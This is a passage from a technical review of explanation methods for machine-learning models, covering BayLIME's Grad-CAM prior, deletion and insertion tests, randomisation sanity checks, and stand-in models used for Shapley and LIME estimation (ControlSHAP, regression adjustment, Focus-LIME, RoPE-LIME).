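| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −1.2 | 0 |

Enlarging the grid to the size of the picture gives the finished heat map. The whole procedure takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, roughly as much computation as one or two queries. For a photo of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that the heat map looked very similar to one made by hiding patches one after another, which takes far more computation.

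Grad-CAM uses the network's internal values, so BayLIME with a Grad-CAM prior is no longer a pure black-box explainer. Someone who can only send pictures to the model through a web service can't use it.

### Turning the heat map into a prior mean

LIME has one coefficient per superpixel, while the enlarged heat map has one value per pixel, so Zhao and colleagues divide the picture with LIME's own segmentation algorithm and average the heat map over each superpixel. *SWAG* similarly averages gradients over superpixels, but uses the result as the explanation itself, and reports better accuracy than Grad-CAM or LIME.

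The averages still have the wrong units. LIME's coefficients for a picture are changes in probability, and heat-map values are not. Zhao and colleagues rescale the averages so that the largest matches the largest coefficient, ignoring signs. If $h_j$ is the average for superpixel $j$ and $b$ is the list of LIME's coefficients, the prior mean is

$$\mu_{0,j} = \frac{\max|b|}{\max|h|}\;h_j$$

Suppose that the four cells above are also the four superpixels, and that the prior has a weight of 0.3 in the final explanation.

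| Superpixel | Heat map | LIME's coefficient | Prior mean | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Top right | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Bottom right | 0 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.14 |

Zhao and colleagues do not specify whether the coefficients that set the scale come from the same samples as the final explanation. If they do, the method uses those samples twice. If a second run then overestimated the top-left coefficient at 0.50, the prior mean for that superpixel would also rise to 0.50, and so would the blend. A prior fixed at 0.40 would have pulled the blend back to 0.47. The prior is supposed to improve consistency because it doesn't depend on the random samples, but here it would not improve consistency for the most important superpixel.

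Using the same samples to set the prior's scale and to fit LIME's coefficients would also weaken any check for conflict between the prior and the samples. When Grad-CAM and LIME rank the same superpixel first, its prior mean automatically matches its coefficient. Setting the scale from a small separate batch of samples, or from explanations of other pictures, would avoid both problems.

The documentation for the BayLIME code lists a script for the Grad-CAM prior but does not explain the rescaling. It shows that the default setting runs ordinary LIME, so a user has to choose the Bayesian version explicitly. A later reimplementation, visualime, lets the user fix the prior precision but accepts no prior mean, so it cannot use a heat map as a prior. The fixed-precision option is described in the code as equivalent to BayLIME's partial-prior setting, but it can only pull coefficients towards zero.

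### Evidence against a class

In the example, the bottom-right superpixel lowers the probability of the class, and LIME gives it a coefficient of −0.20. The heat map gives it zero, the same value as the bottom-left superpixel, where neither filter detected anything. The prior can't distinguish a region that lowers the class probability from one that has no effect, and it gives both zeros the same weight. Blending the prior with LIME's estimate therefore shrinks the negative coefficient to −0.14.

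Selvaraju and colleagues used ReLU to remove negative values because they wanted to locate the object, and negative regions probably belong to other classes. Without ReLU, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the intended class and located it less well. But BayLIME needs an estimate of a coefficient, which can be negative. Without ReLU, the prior estimate for the bottom-right superpixel would be −0.24, close to LIME's −0.20. The prior could also be noisier, so the change would need testing.

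### How firmly to hold the prior

Zhao and colleagues set the prior precision $\lambda$ to the number of feature maps times a resolution ratio, the side length of a feature map divided by that of the input picture. For Inception V3,

$$\lambda = \frac{8}{299} \times 2048 = 54.8$$

| Network | Input | Last convolutional layer | $\lambda$ | Enlargement per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 299 × 299 | 2,048 maps of 8 × 8 | 54.8 | 37 times |
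| Xception | 299 × 299 | 2,048 maps of 10 × 10 | 68.5 | 30 times |
| ResNet-50 | 224 × 224 | 2,048 maps of 7 × 7 | 64 | 32 times |

Zhao and colleagues justify this formula by analogy with LIME. Each feature map captures some aspects of the picture and omits others, so they treat it as "equivalent" to one perturbed sample with some features hidden. They intend the ratio to mimic LIME's kernel weights.

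The analogy is weak because each perturbed sample comes with the model's output on an altered picture, while the 2,048 feature maps all come from one run on the unaltered picture. The maps therefore don't record what happens when part of the picture is missing. The ratio measures how coarse the grid is, which has little to do with how far a sample is from the original.

The formula also depends only on the network's dimensions, so an Inception V3 with random weights would get the same 54.8 as a trained one. ResNet-50 gets a higher precision than Inception V3, although Zhao and colleagues found that Grad-CAM performed noticeably worse on ResNet-50.

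Nor does 54.8 behave like a count of samples in practice. That reading assumes a noise variance of 1, but the outputs here are probabilities, and BayLIME estimates the noise from the samples. Let $s_r$ be the typical gap between the model's output and the surrogate's. If all samples have the same kernel weight, that weight cancels out when the noise is estimated, and the one-feature formula for a superpixel becomes

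$$w = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + n/(2 s_r^2)}$$

With 100 samples and a variance of 1, the prior weight would be 0.52. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest possible for a probability, the weight is 0.22. At a more ordinary standard deviation of 0.2, it is 0.04. With dozens of superpixels, the prior has more influence on combinations that the samples barely cover, and most of its effect may come from these combinations.

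It would be better to set $\lambda$ by measuring the prior's error. A user could run LIME with 2,000 samples on each of 50 pictures, compare the coefficients with the rescaled heat maps, and set $\lambda$ to one divided by the average squared difference. At 0.2 seconds per query, this would take under six hours and would only need to be done once per network. The choice of $\lambda$ would then rest on evidence of how well Grad-CAM predicts LIME's coefficients on that network, rather than on the analogy.

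### The deletion and insertion tests

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a model's prediction for an ordinary photo, so Zhao and colleagues judged the fidelity of explanations with two tests from *RISE* (2018). *RISE* also introduced an explainer that hides random parts of a picture.

The *deletion test* removes features one at a time, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and records the probability of the predicted class after each removal. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A low score is good because the probability fell quickly when the top features were removed. The *insertion test* starts from a blank or blurred picture and adds features in the same order, so a high score is good.

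Suppose a picture has four superpixels, which are removed in the order an explanation ranks them. With one explanation's ranking, the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an area under the curve of 0.28. With another, it falls from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an area of 0.55. The first area is smaller because the first ranking places the influential superpixel earlier.

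These tests don't require human judgement about what the explanation should highlight. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, an explanation that highlights the water is correct, but it would score badly against a box drawn around the boat.

The tests measure only the order of the features. Doubling every coefficient leaves both scores unchanged, and so does shrinking a negative coefficient from −0.20 to −0.14 if its rank stays the same. So the tests can miss much of the damage that the rescaling and ReLU might do.

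The insertion and deletion tests can also reward different explanations. Suppose the network can recognise a dog from either its head or its body. Inserting either one raises the probability at once, but deletion has no effect until both are gone. A ranking that puts the head first and the body last therefore does well on insertion and badly on deletion. *TimeREISE* (2022), which adapts RISE to time series, had the best average scores on both tests, yet in one comparison the order of the explainers reversed between deletion and insertion. The paper attributes this to noisy, spiky gradient maps, which suit the insertion test.

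Removing part of a picture also makes it unnatural. The probability may fall because the network was never trained on pictures with a grey patch there, even if the patch hid nothing important. LIME learns from pictures with hidden patches too, so a test that hides patches in a similar way may favour LIME and BayLIME over Grad-CAM.

### The 2021 experiment

Zhao and colleagues compared BayLIME, LIME, Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP on the three networks in the table above. They used 1,000 randomly selected pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for each sample size from 50 to 500. BayLIME took its prior mean and precision from Grad-CAM and estimated the noise from the samples.

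BayLIME had better average deletion and insertion scores than LIME, most clearly between about 100 and 400 samples. With more samples, the two methods converged, as the formula for the prior weight predicts. Grad-CAM's scores don't depend on the number of samples, and they were better only when there were fewer samples than superpixels. Kernel SHAP did noticeably worse than LIME and BayLIME on both tests and took longer. Computing the heat map added negligible time.

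BayLIME beat both LIME and Grad-CAM in the middle range, so the heat map seems to have contributed information that the samples lacked. That information may have been about photographs in general rather than the network. Photographers tend to put the subject near the centre, so even a crude prior that favours central superpixels might improve the scores. The experiment has no control for this, such as giving BayLIME a heat map from a different photo.

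The ResNet-50 result also lacks a good explanation. Zhao and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM loses more detail when enlarging a 7 × 7 grid to 224 × 224. But that enlarges each side 32 times, less than the 37 times for Inception V3. ResNet-50's grid does have the fewest cells, 49 against 64 and 100 for the other models, so a coarse grid could be part of the problem.

These results date from 2021, and later comparisons have done little to confirm or overturn them. Knab and colleagues found no agreed standard for evaluating LIME variants. Many papers compare a new variant only with the original LIME, and those that include other variants often choose BayLIME because its code is available. But running BayLIME as a baseline doesn't test a Grad-CAM prior. In 2026, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos ran it on tabular data with a prior centred on zero, and their network had no convolutional layer for Grad-CAM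 to use. The comparison by Chugh and colleagues included photographs and a convolutional network, VGG-16, but they mention no Grad-CAM prior and report no deletion or insertion scores.

### When a second explainer adds information

The preference for an explainer that works on a different principle has a statistical basis. Let $s$ be the typical error of the sampled estimate, $p$ the typical error of the prior mean, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two errors. If both errors average zero, giving the prior some weight reduces the expected squared error only when

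$$\rho < \frac{s}{p}$$

A prior whose errors are twice as large as the samples' can still help if the correlation $\rho$ between their errors is below 0.5. If the two are equally accurate, averaging them leaves $(1+\rho)/2$ of the squared error, which is 50% when the errors are uncorrelated and 90% when $\rho = 0.8$.

Grad-CAM gives the same heat map every time, so the map's errors are unrelated to LIME's sampling noise unless the map is rescaled with LIME's samples. LIME also has errors that more samples don't remove, because greying out patches produces unnatural pictures and a linear surrogate may fit badly. A prior from Kernel SHAP would also depend on unnatural pictures if it hid superpixels in the same way. Grad-CAM hides nothing, so it is a better source of a prior for LIME in this respect.

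Two explainers can disagree and both be right because they measure different things. Suppose that a model's output is $2x$ for a feature $x$ up to 0.5 and stays at 1 above that. At $x = 1$, a gradient method gives the feature a score of 0 because a small change in $x$ has no effect on the output. A method that hides the feature by setting it to zero gives it a score of 1 because the output falls from 1 to 0. If the gradient score is used as a prior with a weight of 0.3, the blended score is 0.7, which measures neither the effect of a small change nor the effect of hiding the feature.

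Sarpong and Commey cite a median rank correlation below 0.5, which suggests that disagreement is common. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes it to how explainers handle missing features and interactions between features. It also searches for regions of the input space where explanations agree. An explainer could use these regions to decide when to rely on a borrowed prior, although agreement would not rule out an error that both methods share.

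Attributions can disagree even when they come from the same explainer. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) finds this for models that detect floods in radar images, where a method's attributions change with how it hides parts of the image. A difference between LIME and Grad-CAM may therefore come from LIME's grey patches as much as from Grad-CAM's gradients.

For medical images, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends comparing RISE's maps with those from gradient-based methods and other methods that hide parts of the image, and checking them against regions marked by experts. Comparing the maps shows where they disagree, whereas BayLIME merges its two sources into one set of coefficients.

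### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

A heat map can look convincing even if it doesn't depend on what the network did. For example, an explainer that only traced the edges in a picture would outline the dog in every photo of a dog. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) warns that explainers may have such built-in assumptions.

The usual check is to replace the network's learned weights with random ones and explain the same picture again. If the map barely changes, it can't reflect what the network learned. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) traces the test to Adebayo and colleagues (2018) and describes versions that randomise the whole network at once or one layer after another. A related check is to train a network on shuffled labels, so that it has nothing meaningful to learn, and see whether the explanations change.

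Guided backpropagation, which produces sharp maps from modified gradients, failed the weight test. This affects the choice of prior because Selvaraju and colleagues also offer Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse heat map by a guided-backpropagation map to add detail. That detail may come from the picture rather than from anything the network learned. Zhao and colleagues used plain Grad-CAM.

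Recent results vary widely between methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16, and the maps from one method, SplitLRP, hardly changed (rank correlation of about 1.00). *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) tested its own maps because they looked like the output of an edge detector. After randomising every weight, it found a correlation of only 0.278 across 100 ImageNet pictures and almost no overlap between the selected regions. The two figures are not directly comparable, since randomising three layers leaves most of the network intact.

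The same caution applies to Grad-CAM. Randomising only the layers after the last convolutional one changes the weights $g_k$ but leaves the feature maps unchanged. If most of those maps have high values over the dog, many different weightings will still highlight it. Randomising the convolutional layers as well is a more demanding test.

Sarpong and Commey point out that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. A map can change completely when the weights are randomised and still misdescribe the trained network. A tester could also apply the test to BayLIME by randomising the network, keeping the old heat map as the prior and taking new samples. Whatever remains of the original explanation, beyond what plain LIME retains in the same test, comes from the prior.

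## Simpler stand-in models that correct, direct or replace sampling

A Grad-CAM heat map is a finished list of scores, so BayLIME can only average it with the scores estimated from samples. A *stand-in*, a simpler model that takes over part of the black box's work in an explanation, can do more because an explainer can run it on the same perturbed samples as the black box. It can correct the sampling error in an estimate, identify which parts of a long input are worth sampling, or replace the black box entirely. Replacing the black box saves the most queries, but the explanation's accuracy then depends on how closely the stand-in matches the black box.

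### Subtracting a known error

If a random draw of feature subsets makes a feature look too important in the black box, it will probably do the same in a similar model. When the similar model is simple enough, a formula gives its exact Shapley values. An explainer can then measure the error the same draw produces for the simple model and subtract a corresponding amount from its estimate for the black box.

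Statisticians call the simple model's estimate a *control variate*. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, built a method called ControlSHAP on this idea. For each feature it computes

$$\tilde\phi = \hat\phi_{\text{model}} - c\,\bigl(\hat\phi_{\text{approx}} - \phi_{\text{approx}}\bigr)$$

where the hats mark sampled estimates, $\phi_{\text{approx}}$ is the simple model's exact Shapley value and $c$ is a coefficient. Both estimates must use the same subsets. With separate draws, the two errors would be unrelated and the subtraction would only add noise.

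ControlSHAP's simple model is a Taylor approximation, which matches the black box's slope at the input and, in the quadratic version, its curvature too. If the explainer fills in missing features without regard to the remaining ones, the quadratic version's Shapley values are

$$\phi_{\text{approx},j} = f_j\,(x_j-\mu_j) - \frac12\sum_k f_{jk}\bigl[(x_j-\mu_j)(x_k-\mu_k) + s_{jk}\bigr]$$

Here $f_j$ and $f_{jk}$ are the model's first and second derivatives at the input, $\mu_j$ is the mean of feature $j$, and $s_{jk}$ is the covariance of features $j$ and $k$. For the model $x_1x_2$ at the input (2, 3), with independent features that average zero, the formula assigns each feature 3, half of the output of 6.

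If the explainer accounts for correlations between features, Goldwasser and Hooker use only the linear approximation and treat the features as jointly normal. The formula then contains matrices that take a long time to compute but don't depend on the input, so they can be computed once and reused for every later explanation.

The variance of the corrected estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\phi) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_{\text{model}}) - 2c\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\phi_{\text{model}},\hat\phi_{\text{approx}}) + c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_{\text{approx}})$$

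This is smallest when $c$ equals the covariance divided by $\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_{\text{approx}})$. Substituting that value leaves

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\phi) = (1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_{\text{model}})$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two estimates across draws. Because of the square, a loosely similar model is of little use.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Variance left | Same effect as multiplying the samples by |
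|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 5.3 |
| 0.97 | 6% | 17 |

### Correcting compared with blending

For any fixed $c$, the subtracted term adds no bias, even if the simple model approximates the black box poorly. The sampled estimate $\hat\phi_{\text{approx}}$ averages to the exact value $\phi_{\text{approx}}$, so the subtracted term averages to zero.

In the two-feature model of Létoffé and colleagues, the true Shapley value of feature 1 is 0, but an estimate from a single order of arrival is either 0.25 or −0.25. Suppose a stand-in gives 0.5 and 0.1 for the same two orders. Its exact value is then 0.3, which is wrong for the black box. The table compares a correction with $c = 1$ to a blend that uses 0.3 as the prior mean, with a prior weight of 0.3.

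| Feature that arrives first | Estimate for the black box | Estimate for the stand-in | Stand-in's error | Corrected | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.265 |
| Feature 2 | −0.25 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.05 | −0.085 |
| Average | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

The correction uses only the stand-in's errors, which resemble the black box's errors, and its wrong Shapley value cancels out. The blend uses the Shapley value itself, so 30% of the mistake ends up in the explanation. Repeating the blend with fresh draws and averaging the results would not remove it. (With only two possible orders, $c = 1.25$ would remove the error completely. Real models have far too many orders for that.)

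With a fixed coefficient, the correction can add noise. If the stand-in's errors were −0.2 and 0.2 instead, the corrected estimates would be 0.45 and −0.45. They still average zero, but each is further from the truth than before. ControlSHAP mostly avoids this problem by estimating the best $c$ from the samples, which would give a negative coefficient in this case and one near zero for an unrelated stand-in.

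Estimating $c$ from the same samples reintroduces a small bias. Goldwasser and Hooker looked for it by comparing the sum of the estimated Shapley values with the total they must add up to, and found no sign of it. That check would miss biases that cancel across features.

The user can also estimate how much the correction helped, because the samples that determine $c$ also give an estimate of $\rho$. Goldwasser and Hooker found that the reductions predicted from this estimate closely matched the ones they measured. A prior has no equally direct check, since a harmful prior mean can easily pass a test for conflict with the samples.

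A prior is much easier to obtain, however, because it is only a list of numbers. A control variate must be a model that the explainer can run on every subset and whose exact Shapley values it can calculate, so a heat map can't serve as one. Its sampling errors must also be related to those of the black box. Without that, a stand-in whose Shapley values matched the black box's exactly would be useless as a control variate, though it would still be an ideal prior.

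### How much ControlSHAP reduced the variance

Goldwasser and Hooker used one simulated dataset and four real ones, covering bank marketing, German credit, census income and breast cancer subtypes. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a random forest on each dataset. They then picked 40 inputs and estimated each input's Shapley values 50 times from 1,000 subsets, with and without the correction.

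The table shows the percentage fall in variance when Kernel SHAP supplied the estimates. Each figure is the median for the five most important features, averaged over the 40 inputs.

| Model and treatment of features | Simulated | Bank | Breast cancer | Census | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, independent | 24 | 84 | 87 | 3 | 94 |
| Logistic regression, correlated | 51 | 69 | 94 | 59 | 87 |
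| Neural network, independent | 22 | 25 | 86 | −1 | 80 |
| Neural network, correlated | 51 | 40 | 92 | 51 | 87 |
| Random forest, independent | 37 | 4 | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| Random forest, correlated | 54 | 1 | 17 | 3 | 22 |

In one of the best results, a logistic regression on the bank data needed about 100 samples with the correction to match 1,000 without it for the most important feature. In another, for a neural network on the credit data, the correction reduced the average number of ranking changes between two runs from about 60 to about 20.

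But a logistic regression is already nearly linear, and anyone can read its coefficients. The random forests are closer to the models that black-box explainers are meant for, and their variance fell by only 1% to 22% on the four real datasets. A forest's output moves in steps, so it has no useful slope at a point. Goldwasser and Hooker approximated a slope by changing each feature by a large amount and recording how the output changed, which smooths over the steps. They suspect that steep gradients also explain the weak results for neural networks under the independent treatment, where the approximation is quadratic.

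Those differences also require queries when the explainer has no access to gradients. A quadratic in 20 features has 231 coefficients and takes about as many queries to fit. That is far fewer than the 10,000 model runs behind each Kernel SHAP estimate in this experiment (1,000 subsets with 10 random fillings each), but too many for someone limited to 200 queries.

### Fitting the stand-in to outputs already paid for

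An explainer can avoid gradients by fitting its stand-in to the query results it already has. Many newer estimators start from *maximum sample reuse*, a scheme in which every output contributes to every feature's score, with a positive sign if the feature was present and a negative sign if it was absent. However, the variance grows with the square of the outputs, even if they hardly differ from one another.

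The simplest remedy is to subtract a constant. A constant has Shapley values of zero, so subtracting the same constant from every output doesn't change the Shapley values being estimated. If all the outputs lie between 0.95 and 0.99, subtracting 0.97 leaves numbers between -0.02 and 0.02, which are much easier to average accurately. *Adalina* (2026) estimates the best constant as the samples come in.

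A fitted model $h$ can remove more than a constant can. The estimate for feature $i$ becomes

$$\tilde\phi_i = \phi_i(h) + \frac1m\sum_{S}\bigl[v(S)-h(S)\bigr]\,\gamma_i(S)$$

where $m$ is the number of sampled subsets, $v(S)$ is the black box's output on subset $S$, and $\gamma_i(S)$ is the signed Shapley weight divided by the chance of drawing $S$. The first term is the stand-in's exact Shapley value. The second estimates what the stand-in missed, and its variance depends on the leftover errors $v(S)-h(S)$ instead of the full outputs.

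Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that Kernel SHAP and several other estimators behave almost as if they used this formula with a stand-in that nobody chose explicitly. They stress that $h$ need not be a correct model of $v$. Its Shapley values must be easy to compute, though, or the first term would be as hard to find as the original answer. Linear models meet this condition because their coefficients are their Shapley values, and fast exact algorithms exist for decision trees. Their method, EASE, uses some of its queries in a pilot round to determine which subset sizes to sample more often. It had lower error than existing estimators for the same number of queries.

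*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) tested a linear stand-in and boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the ones before it. It compared relative squared errors on eight datasets with 40 queries per feature. Leverage SHAP, in the table, refines Kernel SHAP by favouring the subsets with most influence on the regression.

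| Estimator | Average error |
|---|---|
| Permutation SHAP (random orders) | 0.00148 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00088 |
| Linear stand-in with correction | 0.00054 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 |
| Tree stand-in with correction | 0.00014 |

The trees beat Leverage SHAP on seven of the eight datasets, but they need enough training data and did worse than Kernel SHAP at small budgets. For datasets with 30 or more features, the black box was itself a random forest, so that an exact answer was available for comparison. This gives a tree stand-in an advantage it might not have with a neural network.

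The correction is unbiased only if the stand-in was not trained on the samples used to correct it. A tree that fits its training samples perfectly has zero error on them, so the second term of the formula vanishes and the explainer returns the tree's own Shapley values uncorrected. Witter and colleagues prevent this with *cross-fitting*. They divide the samples into ten parts, train on nine, correct with the tenth, repeat this for each part and average the ten results. Using all the samples for both training and correction ran 2.6 to 9.9 times faster with trees, but typically gave 1.8 times the error.

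### When to leave the correction out

The same formula can estimate *interactions*, the effects that features have only in combination. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) fits boosted trees to a language model's outputs on partly masked prompts and extracts the important interactions from the trees. This took a tenth as many model runs as an earlier method, SPEX. The extracted interactions describe the trees, and ProxySPEX has no second term to account for what the trees missed about the language model.

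Adding a correction does not always help, because beyond some point it adds more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) derive a bound on the correction's variance. For interactions among up to $k$ of $n$ features, the bound grows in proportion to $n^{k-1}/m$. When $k = 3$, this factor is $100/m$ with 10 features and $3{,}600/m$ with 60.

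Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, or when $m$ is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. In a test on CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, each input had about 60 to 72 features, and the correction made the computation take about ten times as long without improving the explanations. Thies and colleagues also acknowledge that tests on tree-based black boxes may favor tree stand-ins, but their method still performed best on vision models, language models and other networks.

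For ordinary Shapley values, too, an estimator without a correction term had the lowest errors in a recent comparison. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian process as the stand-in, a flexible statistical model that predicts the output on every untried subset and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The explainer repeatedly queries the subsets that should most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values, then returns the Gaussian process's own Shapley values.

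ShapleyOG queries every subset together with its complement, the set of features left out. Shapley values depend only on half the difference between the two outputs, so the stand-in can ignore everything else. In Létoffé and colleagues' two-feature model, the averages for no features, feature 1, feature 2 and both are 3/4, 1, 5/4 and 1. The two orders of arrival disagree when computed from these averages, entirely because of the part that doesn't affect Shapley values. The half-differences are −1/8, −1/8, 1/8 and 1/8. With these in place of the averages, both orders give the exact values, 0 for feature 1 and 1/4 for feature 2.

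Rundel and colleagues tested seven estimators, including the one with corrected trees, on 15 explanation problems with 13 to 111 features. On average, ShapleyOG had the lowest error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 queries, although others beat it on a few problems with 20 features or fewer. ShapleyOG took up to about 15 minutes to choose the subsets for 8,192 queries on the larger problems. When each query took a tenth of a second or more, ShapleyOG still had the lowest error for a given total time. When each query took a hundredth of a second, a method that needed less computation reached the same accuracy sooner.

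Its predecessor *ShaplEIG* (2026) describes the estimate as biased but *consistent*, meaning that it converges on the right answer as queries accumulate, and notes that researchers commonly accept some bias in exchange for lower variance. This is sensible for a single explanation, where only the total error matters to the user. It is riskier when someone averages thousands of explanations to describe a whole model, because random errors mostly cancel out but a shared bias does not.

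### Letting a small model choose where to sample

Long texts pose a different problem because they have so many coefficients to estimate. Explaining an answer about a 6,000-word contract word by word requires 6,000 of them. With 1,000 samples, there are six coefficients per sample, and LIME spreads its scores almost at random over the document. *TracLLM* (2025) also found LIME sub-optimal at tracing a language model's output back to the texts responsible for it.

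Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Focus-LIME*, use a small language model, the *proxy*, to find the passages worth examining before they query the large one, the *target*. The procedure has two phases:

1. LIME explains the proxy's answer with whole paragraphs as features and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It then divides those into sentences and repeats the process until the remaining text is short enough.
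2. LIME explains the target's answer with single words as features, but only within the remaining text. Each of those words has an even chance of being hidden in a sample. All the other text stays in place in every sample.

If 100 words remain, 1,000 queries now provide ten samples per word. The proxy affects which words get a final coefficient, but the coefficients come from the target's outputs.

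The tests used yes/no questions about legal contracts (the CUAD dataset) and scientific papers (Qasper). Liu and colleagues' version of the deletion test measures how far the probability of the target's original answer falls, so higher scores are better. The table gives the average fall over deletions of 1 to 100 words, with Qwen3-30B as the proxy.

| Explanation | GPT-4o, contracts | DeepSeek V3, contracts | GPT-4o, papers | DeepSeek V3, papers |
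|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME on the target, 1,000 samples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME on the proxy, 10,000 samples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Focus-LIME without a proxy | 0.489 | 0.535 | 0.291 | 0.273 |
| Focus-LIME with the proxy | 0.481 | 0.524 | 0.287 | 0.287 |

The zeros exaggerate Focus-LIME's advantage, because deleting 100 nearly random words from a contract rarely changes the answer, and any method that finds the right page will do better. The comparison between the bottom two rows is more informative. Liu and colleagues describe the version without a proxy inconsistently, but the scores make sense if the target model narrowed down the passages itself. If so, the proxy chose passages about as well as the target, and saved the expensive queries that the first phase would otherwise need.

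The explanations also overlapped with the clauses that legal experts had marked as evidence. When Focus-LIME selected twice as many words as the experts had, it included 91% of the words they had marked.

Another experiment suggests that narrowing can also help with short texts. On film reviews averaging 228 words, fixing the least important words raised the deletion score by 11.4% on average. But Liu and colleagues compared the original explanation with the best one found during narrowing. If they also used the deletion score to choose the best one, some improvement was guaranteed.

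### When the proxy discards the wrong passage

A passage that the proxy discards is present in every sample, so the regression can't estimate its influence. Its contribution to the answer goes into the surrogate's constant term, and the passage gets no score. A reader could easily mistake the missing score for evidence that the passage didn't matter.

The mistake can also distort the scores of the words that remain. Suppose that two clauses in a contract both name Illinois law, and the target gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 if either clause is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Sampling both clauses with even odds would give each a coefficient of 0.4. If the proxy keeps only the first clause for sampling, the second is never hidden. Hiding the first then changes nothing, so its coefficient is zero and the explanation shows no evidence for the answer, even though both clauses state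 it.

More queries to the target would not fix this, because every query leaves the discarded clause in place. This makes a stand-in that directs sampling riskier than a control variate, whose errors average out. Its error also differs from a wrong prior mean, which loses influence as samples accumulate.

Two extra queries would catch many such errors. The first keeps only the selected passages. If the answer changes, it depended on text that the proxy discarded. The second deletes only the selected passages. If the answer stays the same, the discarded text was enough to produce it. In the Illinois example, only the second query would detect the problem. The user could then add the next paragraphs on the proxy's list and try again.

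### Explaining one model by running another

*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) goes further and queries the target only once. It addresses closed language models, which outsiders can reach only through a paid service. Explaining such a model by perturbation is expensive, and the answers are hard to compare because a small change in the prompt can produce completely different text.

RoPE-LIME sends the full prompt to the closed model (GPT-4o-mini in the tests) and stores its answer. An open model, Qwen-8B, then computes how probable that answer would be for each copy of the prompt with some words or sentences hidden. As in LIME, a weighted linear regression relates the change in probability to the hidden parts. The regression's kernel measures how far a masked prompt is from the original by matching their word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the open model. These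 embeddings include each word's position through rotary positional embedding (RoPE).

The final score of feature $i$ is its share of the total:

$$a_i = \frac{|\beta_i|}{\sum_j |\beta_j|}$$

The absolute values discard the signs. A sentence that made the answer more likely gets the same score as one that made it less likely by the same amount, so a reader can't tell whether a sentence is evidence for or against the answer.

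Picov and Goru labelled the five most influential words in each of 50 general-knowledge questions. They compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, which has the closed model generate a new text after every change to the prompt. Both methods used 60 perturbed samples.

| Agreement with the human labels | gSMILE, closed model | RoPE-LIME, open model |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap (intersection over union) | 0.248 | 0.364 |
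| F1 | 0.368 | 0.508 |
| AUROC (0.5 is chance) | 0.431 | 0.563 |

F1 combines the share of labelled words found with the share of chosen words that were right. RoPE-LIME scores highest on every measure, but its AUROC of 0.563 is only slightly better than ranking the words at random, and gSMILE does worse than random.

The second test used 418 HotpotQA questions in which annotators had marked the sentences that support the answer. Picov and Goru compared their method of choosing which sentences to hide with hiding one sentence at a time. For texts of 9 to 11 sentences, their method raised F1 from 0.272 to 0.455. They grouped the questions by text length and reported the best of several settings for each group, selected on the same questions, so the advantage would probably be smaller on new questions.

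Both tests measure agreement with people about which words or sentences should matter, but not how the closed model's output changes when those words or sentences are missing. Suppose GPT-4o-mini can give a film director's birthplace from its training alone, while Qwen-8B can give it only if the text states it. RoPE-LIME would highlight the sentence with the birthplace and score well against the annotators, yet deleting that sentence would leave GPT-4o-mini's answer unchanged.

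RoPE-LIME therefore explains Qwen-8B's behaviour. Its scores show which parts of the prompt make the closed model's answer plausible to Qwen-8B. That may be useful for finding supporting evidence in a document, where it matters little which model relied on it. It is a poor basis for auditing the closed model, because Qwen-8B may not share the faults an auditor is looking for. The zeros for proxy explanations in the Focus-LIME tests are a reason for caution, although the difference between the models may not have caused them, since those explanations also had to score thousands of words.

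A few more queries to the closed model would provide some evidence. The user could delete the three highest-scoring sentences, then three low-scoring ones, and see which deletion changes the answer.

An open model could also serve as a control variate. Ten sentences have 1,024 possible subsets, few enough to run the open model on all of them and calculate its exact Shapley values. The explainer would then run the closed model on perhaps 60 of those subsets and correct its estimates using the known errors in the open model's estimates. This requires a service that returns the probability of a given answer, which many don't offer. With such a service, the explanation would describe the closed model, and the correlation between the two models' estimates would show how useful the open model had been.

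## A backdoor detector's findings as a prior

Heat maps and stand-in models can help explain any prediction, whereas a testing tool looks for one kind of fault in a model. Its findings also provide information about which features matter. Zhao and colleagues tried using such findings as a prior, with a tool that detects backdoors in image-recognition networks.

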